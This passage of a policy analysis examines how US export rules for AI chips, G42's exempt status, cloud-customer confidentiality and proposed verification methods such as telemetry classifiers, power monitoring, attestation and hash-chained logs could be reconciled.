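Commerce may have anticipated this by putting the duties into a separate contract with G42 or an understanding between the governments. The assurance agreement with Microsoft may also contain reporting terms. None of these texts is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether G42 still reports to BIS on the chips it received under the approval. It is also unclear whether the old conditions would return if G42's place on the list lapsed.

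#### The date and the meaning of "U.S. companies"

The expiry date in the regulation is 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. Morgan Lewis mistakenly gives it as 270 days after 6 April 2027.

The rule's introduction and its legal text also differ. According to the introduction, G42 and Core42 will have to apply for authorization to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. The legal text does not include this condition, and their status expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Even if G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it would lose its status unless BIS published or sent a notice before the deadline.

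BIS does not define "US company", as Morgan Lewis points out. The term could mean a company incorporated in the United States, headquartered there, or owned mainly by Americans. In July, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. US chip rules usually go by where a company is headquartered, and a minority sale would not move G42's headquarters, so it would make G42 a US company only if BIS chose a looser definition.

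### Whether an American owner removes the conflict

Recipients on the list can receive chips without a licence, and therefore without licence conditions. G42 could keep this exemption by becoming American, but the UAE's government agencies have it without being American. BIS could also grant it permanently to an Emirati company, or require reports from an American one.

American ownership would expose G42 to other US demands. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, makes clear that a communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction must produce data it controls in response to a valid warrant or similar order, even if the data is stored abroad. The act gives providers a special right to object when disclosure would break a foreign country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States under the act. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, but the UAE does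 not. BIS can also issue subpoenas in export investigations, and it can enforce them far more easily against a company with offices and executives in the United States.

If G42 became an American company, UAE law would still apply to its data in Abu Dhabi. The health law restricts exports of patient data whether the server's owner is Emirati or American. If a US court ordered G42 to produce a hospital's files, the company would face contradictory orders from two countries, either of which could punish it. Today G42 is an Emirati company with its main assets in the UAE, so it is in a better position to refuse a US order.

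If G42 created a parent company in Delaware, a US court could order the parent to produce data it controlled in Abu Dhabi. A US court would gain much less power to obtain G42's data if Americans only bought a fifth of the shares, because those shareholders would not normally control its customer files.

Customers would be less likely to be covered by routine reports to BIS and more likely to be affected by individual US demands. An Emirati start-up that trains a chatbot on public text might welcome this change. A hospital, ministry or European bank that chose G42 because it was not American would have reason to object. Such a customer could move its work to a locally owned provider, but that provider might need a BIS licence for its chips, with the reporting conditions that G42 had avoided. Changing the buyer's nationality therefore shifts much of the conflict to customers, who must choose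 between exposure to routine reporting and exposure to individual demands.

A privately owned operator in Abu Dhabi with the same 2,000 H100s and the same three customers as the operator in Riyadh would need a licence for its chips because it is not on BIS's list, and its reporting duties would depend on that licence. UAE data law should let it report the chips, the three company names and how many chips each company rents. The hospital's patient data must stay in the country. If the bank is in the DIFC, the operator should refer any request for employees' names to the bank, so that the bank can carry out the Article 28 checks. If the operator sold the business to G42 in January, new chips could arrive without a licence until 6 April. The software company's 800 chips would still need a licence under the remote-access rule by 17 February, and the hospital would have to consider what would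 happen to its files if G42 became a US company.

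## What customer confidentiality prevents an operator from reporting

Data law would probably allow the operators in Frankfurt, Mumbai, Riyadh and Abu Dhabi to tell BIS that the bank rents chips from them, but the bank's contract may still forbid it. Cloud customers often negotiate confidentiality terms that are stricter than data law, and some now rent hardware that prevents the operator from seeing their work.

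### What customers want to keep secret

An AI developer's most valuable secret is often its model weights. Training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, but someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training. Developers also protect their training data, and often the size and timing of their training runs, which a competitor could use to guess when a new model will appear.

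Hospitals and banks have legal duties of secrecy as well. Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence for a doctor to reveal a patient's secrets. The doctor may share what a service provider needs to do its work, but the provider's staff can then go to prison for up to a year if they disclose those secrets without authority. A technician in Frankfurt who sent BIS a file containing a hospital's patient records could therefore be prosecuted personally. Under Swiss banking law, a bank's employees and agents can face up to three years in prison for disclosing clients' secrets, and a Swiss bank's agents might include its cloud provider's staff. For a defence ministry, even the number of chips it rents may be a state secret.

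### What cloud contracts allow

Most cloud contracts are private, but the US neocloud CoreWeave has filed two with the Securities and Exchange Commission, leaving out some commercial terms.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers "bare metal" service, in which the customer rents whole servers and runs its own software on them. CoreWeave may not access, use or disclose anything that OpenAI uploads, creates or stores there. It also has "no obligation (or right)" to examine that data for information subject to a particular law. An operator with the same terms could not inspect a customer's jobs to check whether they only ranked products for an online shop, even if such use would exempt the customer from the remote-access rule.

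The contract makes an exception for disclosures needed to comply with a law, a subpoena or a binding demand from a regulator "with oversight authority over CoreWeave". CoreWeave must take legal advice, notify OpenAI in writing first and help it seek a court order to keep the information confidential. BIS has authority over CoreWeave, an American company. If the Frankfurt operator had the same clause, its lawyers would have to decide whether BIS counts as such a regulator, since BIS has jurisdiction over the chips but does not supervise German companies. Nvidia is not a regulator, so the exception would not cover data the operator sends under Nvidia's own programme.

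CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta also protects information about Meta other than the contents of its jobs. It defines "Customer Information" as everything CoreWeave obtains in connection with the agreement, except the data Meta puts on the servers, which other clauses protect. That seems to include records of how many chips Meta used and when. CoreWeave may disclose information to a government to comply with a binding court order or subpoena, or to deal with fraud and security problems. A routine report to BIS every six months does not fit any of these exceptions well. The contract could not excuse CoreWeave from a duty under US regulations, but a foreign operator with the same terms might have to choose between breaching the contract and breaching its licence.

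Some contracts limit telemetry directly. Law Insider's *Common use of Aggregate Statistics Clause in Contracts* reproduces a term from three CoreWeave agreements that allows the company to collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilization. The statistics must not be "sufficient to enable the discovery" of the customer's data or confidential information. Law Insider also reproduces a looser version from two other CoreWeave agreements that lets the company use the statistics for any internal purpose as long as they do not identify the customer. Under the stricter version, an operator would probably need the customer's consent to collect power readings for export control. Under the looser version, it could collect them without consent, but a tenant that fills a whole building would be easy to identify from the readings.

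Smaller customers usually accept standard terms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises not to access or use customers' content except to provide its services or to comply with the law or a binding government order. The full clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, similarly limits disclosure of content to any government and requires AWS to notify the customer unless the law forbids it. The clause covers "Your Content", which does not obviously include the customer's name or the number of chips it rents. A hospital on such terms would have a weaker objection than Meta would to the operator reporting a simple usage total.

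Customer contracts can also limit what an operator does once it suspects a problem. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets it suspend service only for a short list of reasons, such as an injunction or a binding regulatory demand, and a suspicious power reading is not on the list. If the software company's contract had similar terms, the Frankfurt operator might need the company's agreement to cut its allocation from 800 chips to 750, even though the cut would avoid the need for a BIS licence.

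### What an operator can see without opening a job

An operator has to know a lot about its customers to bill them and keep the machines running. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) interviewed cloud providers and read their privacy policies to learn what data they already collect. Providers know who the customer is and how it pays, which chips it rents and for how long, how much power the machines draw, and how much data passes between them. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. They normally cannot inspect the customer's code, its data or the settings it chose for training.

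Customers can lie about their identity, but they can hardly change the billing records. They can also disguise patterns in power use and network traffic, usually by slowing their own work.

An operator can calculate from billing records alone the most computation a tenant could have done. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the software company's 800 chips could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁴ of them in 90 days. Real jobs never run at full speed, and at 34 per cent of the maximum, a figure that Heim and colleagues use for H100s, the total falls to about 2.1 × 10²⁴. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the company almost certainly did not train such a model on these chips alone in that time. But the operator cannot tell from the billing records whether the company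 trained one model, trained fifty small ones or only ran a chatbot.

The operator can see even less when it provides bare-metal service. The Fleet Intelligence agent runs on each server's operating system, which the tenant controls, so the operator would probably need the tenant's help to install the agent and keep it running.

### How confidential computing hides the work

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but the machine has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and the operator could in principle read it then. Confidential computing prevents this. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list European privacy law and US laws on health and financial data among the reasons it is in demand.

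The server's main processor first creates a protected virtual machine, whose memory the operator's software cannot read. The virtual machine and the Nvidia chip establish a shared secret key and encrypt everything that passes between them. The tenant then uses attestation to check that the hardware is genuine and in its protected mode before running its program. When the virtual machine shuts down, the system destroys the keys.

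Confidential computing protects more data on newer chips. On Blackwell systems, it covers the model's weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers in memory and on the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia's eight-chip mode for the older Hopper generation leaves the links between chips unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that Google Cloud offers its confidential H100 service only on single-chip machines. The 2,000 H100s in the example are therefore poorly suited to a large confidential training run, but the Blackwell chips in the operator's next order would not have this limitation.

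In full confidential mode, Nvidia also switches off the chip's performance counters, which record its activity in detail, because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. An auditor would want those counters to establish what a tenant ran. For maintenance, the operator can still see only anonymous data about the card's health.

| Information | Ordinary rental | Full confidential mode |
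|---|---|---|
| Tenant's name, chips rented and hours | Visible | Visible |
| Power drawn by the server | Visible | Visible to an outside meter |
| Amount of traffic entering and leaving | Visible | Visible |
| Detailed activity counters on the chip | Often visible | Switched off |
| Weights, training data and prompts | Within technical reach, but usually barred by contract | Hidden |

If the bank chooses this mode, the operator can still tell BIS how many chips the bank rents, but neither the operator nor an inspector who visits the building can check the bank's account of what the chips do. The operator can also truthfully tell BIS that it has no job contents to hand over, which protects the bank better than a promise not to hand them over. Only the bank could then prove what it ran, unless outside measurements are good enough.

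### Telling training from inference by power and telemetry

Several research groups have tried to identify workloads from coarse measurements. They mostly try to tell whether a chip is training a model (adjusting its weights) or doing inference (using a finished model). The remote-access rule counts both, but a licence could allow a Chinese-owned tenant to run models but not train them.

Training has a physical signature because it includes two steps that inference omits. After the model processes a batch of data, the chip calculates how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the batch, and then updates the weights.

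#### Counters on the chip

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they read nine standard counters, including power, temperature, memory in use and how busy the chip was. Their classifier, a "random forest" that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It was almost as accurate on a chip model left out of its data when it was built from data on the other eight, but when it was built from data on only one consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent.

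The researchers also played the part of customers trying to hide training. They repeatedly devised new disguises and retrained the classifier on them. The classifier caught every disguise it had already seen, but only 43 to 87 per cent of unfamiliar ones designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it.

About 3 per cent of its readings of innocent work were false alarms. If that rate held in a real data centre, a hospital using 400 chips purely for inference would have about 12 wrongly flagged at any moment. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that an error rate of 5 per cent might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The classifiers they reviewed had reached about 95 per cent accuracy, mostly on jobs that researchers ran themselves with standard software.

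The counter readings must also be reliable, and the operator's software could return false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-resistant hardware, but such hardware does not yet protect these counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tests an alternative for untrusted machines, based on how long a chip takes to respond to set tasks.

#### Measuring power from outside

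Inspectors can avoid relying on counters that may be forged by using their own probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary workloads, including 17 language models. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models their classifier had not been trained on. One disguise that was new to the classifier reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, until they added a rule to detect the brief drop in power when a chip updates the weights. Every disguise they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

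An inspector could record a tenant's declared work and look for departures from it, instead of learning what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small model. The method detected at least 99.9 per cent of the recordings of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, 2,000 chips would produce about 227 false alarms an hour.

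The monitor also depends on an honest and complete first recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor flagged idle chips as suspicious almost constantly, which an inspector would notice. When the recording included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising an alarm. A hospital might need a new recording each time it changes its software, and each one would give a dishonest tenant another chance to tamper with it.

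A single power meter for a whole building would be cheaper and less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the rise and fall in power, about once a second, that occurs as thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The study used no measurements from a real data centre, and other loads with a similar rhythm also triggered the detector.

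They also assumed that one job used 90 per cent of the computing load. In Frankfurt the software company has 40 per cent of the chips, and the hospital and the bank have the rest. A building meter might show that someone was training a model, but not who, and the operator would then have to investigate all three tenants.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reported that no published study had given a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. The later studies give such rates, but only from single chips and simulations. None of these classifiers distinguishes recommender systems from other AI work, so none could be used to determine whether the software company qualifies for the exemption.

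### What coarse readings give away

Rahman and Tajdari call their counters privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or code. That is true of each reading, but a long series of readings can still reveal confidential information. Their own result shows that readings can reveal that a developer has started training, which the developer may want to keep secret.

Power and temperature can reveal more than that. *Energon* (2025) shows that a cloud customer who shares a chip with another customer can infer details of the design of the other's transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots. The attack uses only power and temperature readings from standard tools. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other work in which researchers recovered models' designs and even weights from physical signals, and reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided work among its parts. Some of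 these attacks need measurements far more detailed than a report to BIS would contain, but *Energon* used the same kinds of readings that operators routinely collect.

What an operator can report depends as much on the detail and frequency of the data as on its subject. A statement that a bank rented 600 chips between January and June reveals little about the bank's work. Readings from each chip every second over the same period could show when the bank retrained its trading model and roughly what kind of model it was. A contract that forbids statistics that could reveal confidential information may allow the operator to report the total but not the readings.

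### The industry case against mandatory tracking

US trade groups oppose the Chip Security Act partly because they expect foreign customers to distrust any reporting channel. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, answers the trade groups in its paper *The Chip Security Act*.

#### From location to workloads

The Information Technology Industry Council accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are. In the DQIndia article, Mike Flynn objects to the government requiring such checks, and especially to the bill's mention of "workload verification methods". Flynn argues that even alluding to reports on customers' tasks would worry governments and companies in friendly countries.

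CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check reveals nothing about what a chip computes. Companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group adds that operators already collect far more revealing data, including patterns in power use that could expose training schedules.

This is a good answer about location checks, but Flynn also worries about what Congress or the Commerce Department might require later. The comparison with existing data is weaker, because a customer that lets an operator watch for overheating has not agreed to let it forward the readings. Supporters could address much of the objection by removing workload verification from the bill.

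#### Security

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, warned that a compulsory mechanism would give hackers a new way into chips used by hospitals, armies and power companies. The early text it was criticizing also told officials to study ways of modifying smuggled chips, which the group feared would lead to a remote kill switch. It compared the plan with the Clipper chip, a 1993 US encryption device with built-in government access. A researcher found a serious flaw in that access system the next year, and hardly anyone adopted the chip.

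CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause under which the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or "geofencing", which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A location check could use the attestation channel that chips already have, and unlike the Clipper chip, it could not let officials read private messages. These points largely answer the fear of a kill switch, but they do less to address concerns about location records, which a hostile state would want for any site that hosts military work.

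#### Whether it would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. CAIS Action Fund points to a working prototype on H100s and to Nvidia's statement that software for verifying location is "technically feasible to develop". It objects to a demand for testing at global scale, arguing that nobody can do this while the industry opposes deploying the method.

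Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private view, which MIT Technology Review published in November 2026, supports the reply. As Newsroom America relays it, Nvidia's representatives told Foster in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing. Foster cosponsors the bill, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, Nvidia announced later that month that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

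The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might belong to Google's cloud or serve a Chinese shell company, and its location would be the same either way. The bill's supporters agree that it checks only where chips are. To tell the two cases apart, BIS needs the customer's name and ownership, which contracts often keep confidential.

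#### Lost sales

Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". Flynn would rather give BIS more staff and money. CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification the United States must choose between broad export restrictions, which push other countries towards Chinese technology, and tolerating smuggling, which lets more chips reach China. The group cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. More inspectors would help, but they would want to see records, so Flynn's alternative would still conflict with customer confidentiality.

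### China's summons over the H20

Suspicion of tracking has already affected Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for China to comply with US export limits. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that the US government would let it resume sales of the chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the H20's alleged "backdoor" risks. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for compulsory tracking and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained such technology.

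Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It then issued a public statement, quoted by CAIS Action Fund: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia distinguished hidden hardware functions from optional software, writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia's reported H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The summons cannot explain all of that fall, because Washington had stopped sales for part of the year, Chinese chipmakers were improving, and Beijing had its own reasons to favour them. But the case supports Flynn's argument in one respect, because a bill that Congress had not passed gave a foreign regulator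 a reason to question a chip with no known tracker.

Nvidia's distinction has since become harder to defend. A foreign neocloud that switches off Fleet Intelligence may lose its next order of chips, so a suspicious customer may not think that being able to switch it off gives the neocloud much control.

### Limits on an acceptable design

A reporting system that customers such as OpenAI, the hospital and the bank could accept would have to meet several conditions:

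- **It leaves the job closed.** The operator must be able to make its report without a right to inspect code, weights or data, since its contracts may deny it that right.
- **It sends totals.** The number of chips each tenant rented over several months is enough to apply the 12 million TPP threshold. Second-by-second readings should stay in the building unless there is a specific reason to examine them.
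- **The customer knows beforehand.** A contract can name the facts that the operator will report and the recipients. For anything else, the operator needs a binding written demand, and the customer needs time to challenge it.
- **It works in confidential mode.** A system that requires the bank to turn off its protection would exclude the customers with the most to lose.
- **An alarm starts an inquiry.** With the error rates published so far, the operator should ask the tenant for an explanation before it reports a violation or suspends the service.
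- **It cannot disable the chip.** Outside experts should be able to check this in the software's source code.

Within these limits, an operator could report chip counts and locations, and could also report company names and computing totals if its customers agreed. The exemption for recommender systems is much harder to reconcile with these limits, because invoices and power meters don't show what kind of program the software company runs. Unless the company can prove what kind it is without revealing its work to the operator, the operator must either trust a written assurance or apply for a licence.

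## Verification methods that reveal less

BIS mostly needs answers to narrow questions, such as whether the chips are still at the approved site and whether a tenant is large enough to require a licence. An operator can sometimes answer them without sending its records out of Frankfurt or Riyadh. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such answers credible, from checks that existing chips could support to cryptographic proofs that require many times as much computing as the work they verify.

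No US rule in force lets an operator submit only a "pass" result in place of a required report. A validated operator in Riyadh, for example, would still have to list its customers unless BIS agreed otherwise in its authorization letter. These methods are obvious candidates for the flexibility that the June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act would offer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that the declared uses of chips are accurate and lawful, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The paper is about treaties between rival states, covering thousands of chips over several months, so its standard of proof is stricter than most export cases need. The division still matters for the Frankfurt operator, because most methods that reveal little can check an operator's declarations but cannot detect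 undeclared uses.

### Attestation checked inside the country

Fleet Intelligence sends the chips' signed evidence to Nvidia. A verifier on a server in Frankfurt could make the same checks and send out only the result. It would need Nvidia's certificates, the reference values for approved firmware, and a list of the chips that should be at the site. The exporter already has that list from its sales records and could send it to Germany, so no serial numbers would need to leave the country. The verifier would challenge each chip and test its signed reply as Nvidia's service does, while a nearby landmark server timed the reply. It would then look for the chip on the list and sign a message giving the date, the site and the word "pass" or "fail".

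BIS would receive only that message, without hostnames, power readings or serial numbers. A "fail" would lead to questions or an inspection.

The rule for passing has to allow for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 export-controlled chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, the operator would replace about nine of its 2,000 chips a year, and others would not reply for a few hours during maintenance. If one missing reply failed the whole site, BIS would receive many false alarms. A better rule would allow a few missing replies for a fixed number of days if the operator kept a record of the repairs.

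BIS would have to trust the verifier, because someone who controlled it could make it sign "pass" without contacting any chips. Running the verifier in protected hardware would help, since BIS could then check which program had signed the message, but it would still matter who ran the machine. Both sides would also depend on Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

Most of the parts needed for attestation already exist. Nvidia publishes software that lets customers check a chip's evidence on their own machines. The software normally fetches reference values and certificate information from Nvidia over the internet, so an isolated site would need local copies. Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and rates attestation based on existing commercial hardware as "near-term". A version that could withstand attacks by a government with physical access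 to the chips still requires research and development.

### A yes-or-no answer to a legal threshold

To apply the 12 million TPP limit, an exporter needs only a yes or no from the operator, not the names of the companies from China and the other listed places. The operator can work out the answer from its customer records:

*T* = 15,800 × (number of H100s rented by companies from the listed places)

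Here 15,800 is the approximate TPP of one H100, and only the software company's chips count. With 800 chips, *T* is 12,640,000, so the answer to "Is the total above 12,000,000?" is yes. With 750 chips, the answer is no. The operator could then sign a statement such as "On no day between 1 January and 30 June did the computing we supplied to companies from the listed places exceed 12,000,000 TPP."

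The words "on no day" matter because the rule appears to limit capacity, not average use. If the company rented 700 chips for five months and 800 for one month, its average would be about 11.3 million TPP, but it would have been over the limit for that one month. Linked sites also need a single joint answer, because the truthful answer for each site could be no even if their combined total was over the limit.

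The statement reveals the period, the sites covered and one fact about the total. It protects the software company only while the answer is no, because a licence application would normally name the company.

A series of such answers can reveal much more than one. If BIS could choose a new threshold each time, it could ask whether the company had more than 1,000 chips, then more than 500, then more than 750, and so on. Eleven questions could identify any number from 0 to 2,000, because eleven yes-or-no answers distinguish 2,048 possibilities. The operator should therefore agree with BIS on the threshold and the reporting dates in advance.

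The same approach could work for a limit on the total amount of computation. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which a cloud provider calculates this figure for each customer:

computation = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

In their design, providers would report the figures to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. If the operator instead reported only whether computing use had stayed below a threshold, it would not need to disclose the figures and might not even have to measure utilization. Even at full speed, the software company's 800 chips could not perform 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in 90 days, so the operator could truthfully state that the company had stayed below that figure, whatever it was running.

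An operator could produce these answers today with a spreadsheet, but whoever receives them has to trust the ownership file behind them. If the software company had concealed its Hong Kong parent, the operator would leave the company's chips out of *T* and give a wrong answer in good faith. A tenant could also spread its work across several providers, as Avellar and Grunewald warn. If it rented 700 chips from each of two unconnected operators, both could answer no, and no one could see the combined total without shared information.

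### Logs that stay at home and fingerprints that travel

A threshold answer would be more credible if the operator could not later rewrite the records behind it. The operator can keep the full log in the country and send BIS only a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same value, changing one character gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same value.

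A hash chain links the fingerprints in order. Let *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ be the log's records, H the hash function and *h*₀ an agreed starting value. The operator calculates:

*h*₁ = H(*h*₀, *r*₁)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *r*₂)

and so on, up to

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

At the end of each day, the operator sends the latest value to BIS. Suppose record *r*₂ lists 800 chips for the software company on 2 March, and in June the operator changes the figure to 750. The new record gives a different *h*₂, which changes *h*₃ and every value after it. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets a value that does not match the one BIS received in March. The operator could change *r*₂ unnoticed only before sending the value for 2 March.

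Short records need extra protection because a recipient could guess that a record contains "software company, 800 chips", hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match. To prevent this, the operator adds a long random number to each record before hashing it and keeps that number secret.

Privacy laws may later require the operator to erase names, which would break the chain if the names were in the log. The operator can instead keep the names in a separate file and log only a fingerprint of each name, protected by a random number. It can then delete a name and its random number without changing the chain.

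*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, uses a hash chain in its blueprint for checking the training of large models. An auditor signs the chain's final value before opening the random seed that determines which steps to check, because an operator that knew the selection beforehand could correct only those records. The blueprint also arranges the data in Merkle trees, in which fingerprints are hashed together in pairs until one remains. A log with one record per chip per day would have 362,000 records from January to June. With a Merkle tree, an auditor could use 19 other fingerprints to check that a record belonged to the log, without seeing the other records.

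#### How many records to check

An auditor in Frankfurt could examine a random sample and compare each record with invoices, contracts and the chips' own readings. If a share *f* of the records is false, a random check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a true one. All *k* checks land on true records with a chance of (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

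With *f* = 1 per cent and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The size of the log hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of false records | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

If the operator hid 50 of the software company's chips every day by listing them under another tenant's name, 2.5 per cent of the records would be false, and 300 checks would almost certainly find one. If it did so for only one week in the half-year, the share would fall to about 0.1 per cent and the chance of discovery to about 25 per cent. The auditor could raise that chance by taking a separate sample from each week, or by looking more closely at weeks when the total was near the limit.

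The formula holds only if the auditor recognizes every false record in the sample, but a false record supported by a false invoice may pass. If the auditor recognizes only half of the false records, the share of records detectable as false falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking the chips themselves. BIS could name a random serial number and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to, for example, the nearest US embassy. Ten such requests would almost certainly expose an operator that had sold half its chips, but would have less than a 10 per cent chance of exposing one that had sold 1 per cent.

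#### Records that nobody made

A fingerprint depends only on the records that go into it. If the operator rented 100 chips to the software company and never logged the rental, the chain would still be valid and have no gaps, and BIS would have nothing to check the log against. Numbering the records would expose a record that was later deleted, but not one that was never made. The sampling formula does not help either, because an auditor can sample only logged records.

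The log's totals can help show whether chips are missing from it. The operator's 2,000 chips provide 48,000 chip-hours a day, and the log should include all of them, even idle time. If it left out 100 chips, the total would be only 45,600. The operator could fill the gap by recording those chips as idle, but power meter readings might then not match the log. Neither check would reveal extra chips in another building.

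In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies keep logs of this kind to check an agreed slowdown in AI research. Each company would record the chip-hours of every workload, with details such as the user and the model. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak for this purpose, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For the Frankfurt operator, 6 per cent is 120 chips, or about 1.9 million TPP. That would be accurate enough if the software company rented 300 chips, but not if it rented 750, which would put it only about 0.15 million TPP below the limit.

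Hash-chained logs are ready to use. Git, a common system for tracking changes to software, uses the same structure. But operators lack a format that BIS has agreed to accept and an auditor with the right to open the sampled records.

### Workload certificates signed by the hardware

The operator's own log is poor evidence for the recommender exemption. A workload certificate could provide better evidence. It is a statement, signed by protected hardware, that records which program ran, on what data and with what result. Baker and colleagues describe certificates that could link a trained model to specific code and data, or a piece of text to the model and prompt that produced it.

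A reviewer trusted by both sides might examine the software company's program in confidence, confirm that it ranks products for an online shop, and record its fingerprint. When each of the 800 chips starts, a feature called secure boot would allow only approved system software to load. That software would take the fingerprint of the tenant's program and sign it and the running time with the chip's key. A verifier in Germany would compare the signed certificates with the reviewed program. BIS would then learn that all 800 chips ran an approved recommender in March, but neither BIS nor the operator would see the code.

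The hard part is deciding what the fingerprint covers. Many AI programs are general tools whose behaviour depends on the model and data they load, so the certificate has to identify those too. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a tenant could disguise the model or the data. Each software update would also change the fingerprint and might need a new review.

Certificates could reveal undeclared work on known chips, which a hash chain cannot do. Baker and colleagues think permanent secure boot may be able to force a chip to issue a certificate for every job and prevent the operator from deleting any. To deal with hidden chips, they consider hardware that blocks workloads that break the rules. Customers who already fear a kill switch would be unlikely to accept such hardware.

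Everyone involved would have to trust the chip's security, which has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security technology from Intel and AMD. Some hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing the operator's 2,000 chips would cost $60 million at $30,000 per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use for illustration.

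The security needed depends on who might cheat. Ansari expects commercial companies to attack mainly the software, and thinks current techniques can in principle stop most such attacks. A state could open individual chips in a laboratory, but could hardly do so to thousands of them. Ansari therefore recommends making hardware that shows signs of tampering, which inspectors can look for, rather than trying to make tampering impossible. That standard seems reasonable for a neocloud in Frankfurt.

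Only limited versions of these methods exist so far. Developers released an open-source form of workload certificate in 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. In April 2026, Ansari judged that workload attestation still needed research and development, partly because protected modes did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips. Nvidia's Blackwell systems now protect the links between chips, but this still falls far short of a complete record of an 800-chip job. A tamper-resistant counter of a chip's operations is further off. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years before enough chips had it.

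Baker and colleagues also describe using a small, separate cluster to rerun random parts of a declared job and compare the results. This approach does not rely on the security of the operator's chips. The inspecting side would supply and secure the machines, while the operator would control everything that left the room, so that only a verdict came out. The method needs tests to catch a tenant that fabricates results instead of computing them, and nobody has yet tried it at the scale they envision.

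### Zero-knowledge proofs

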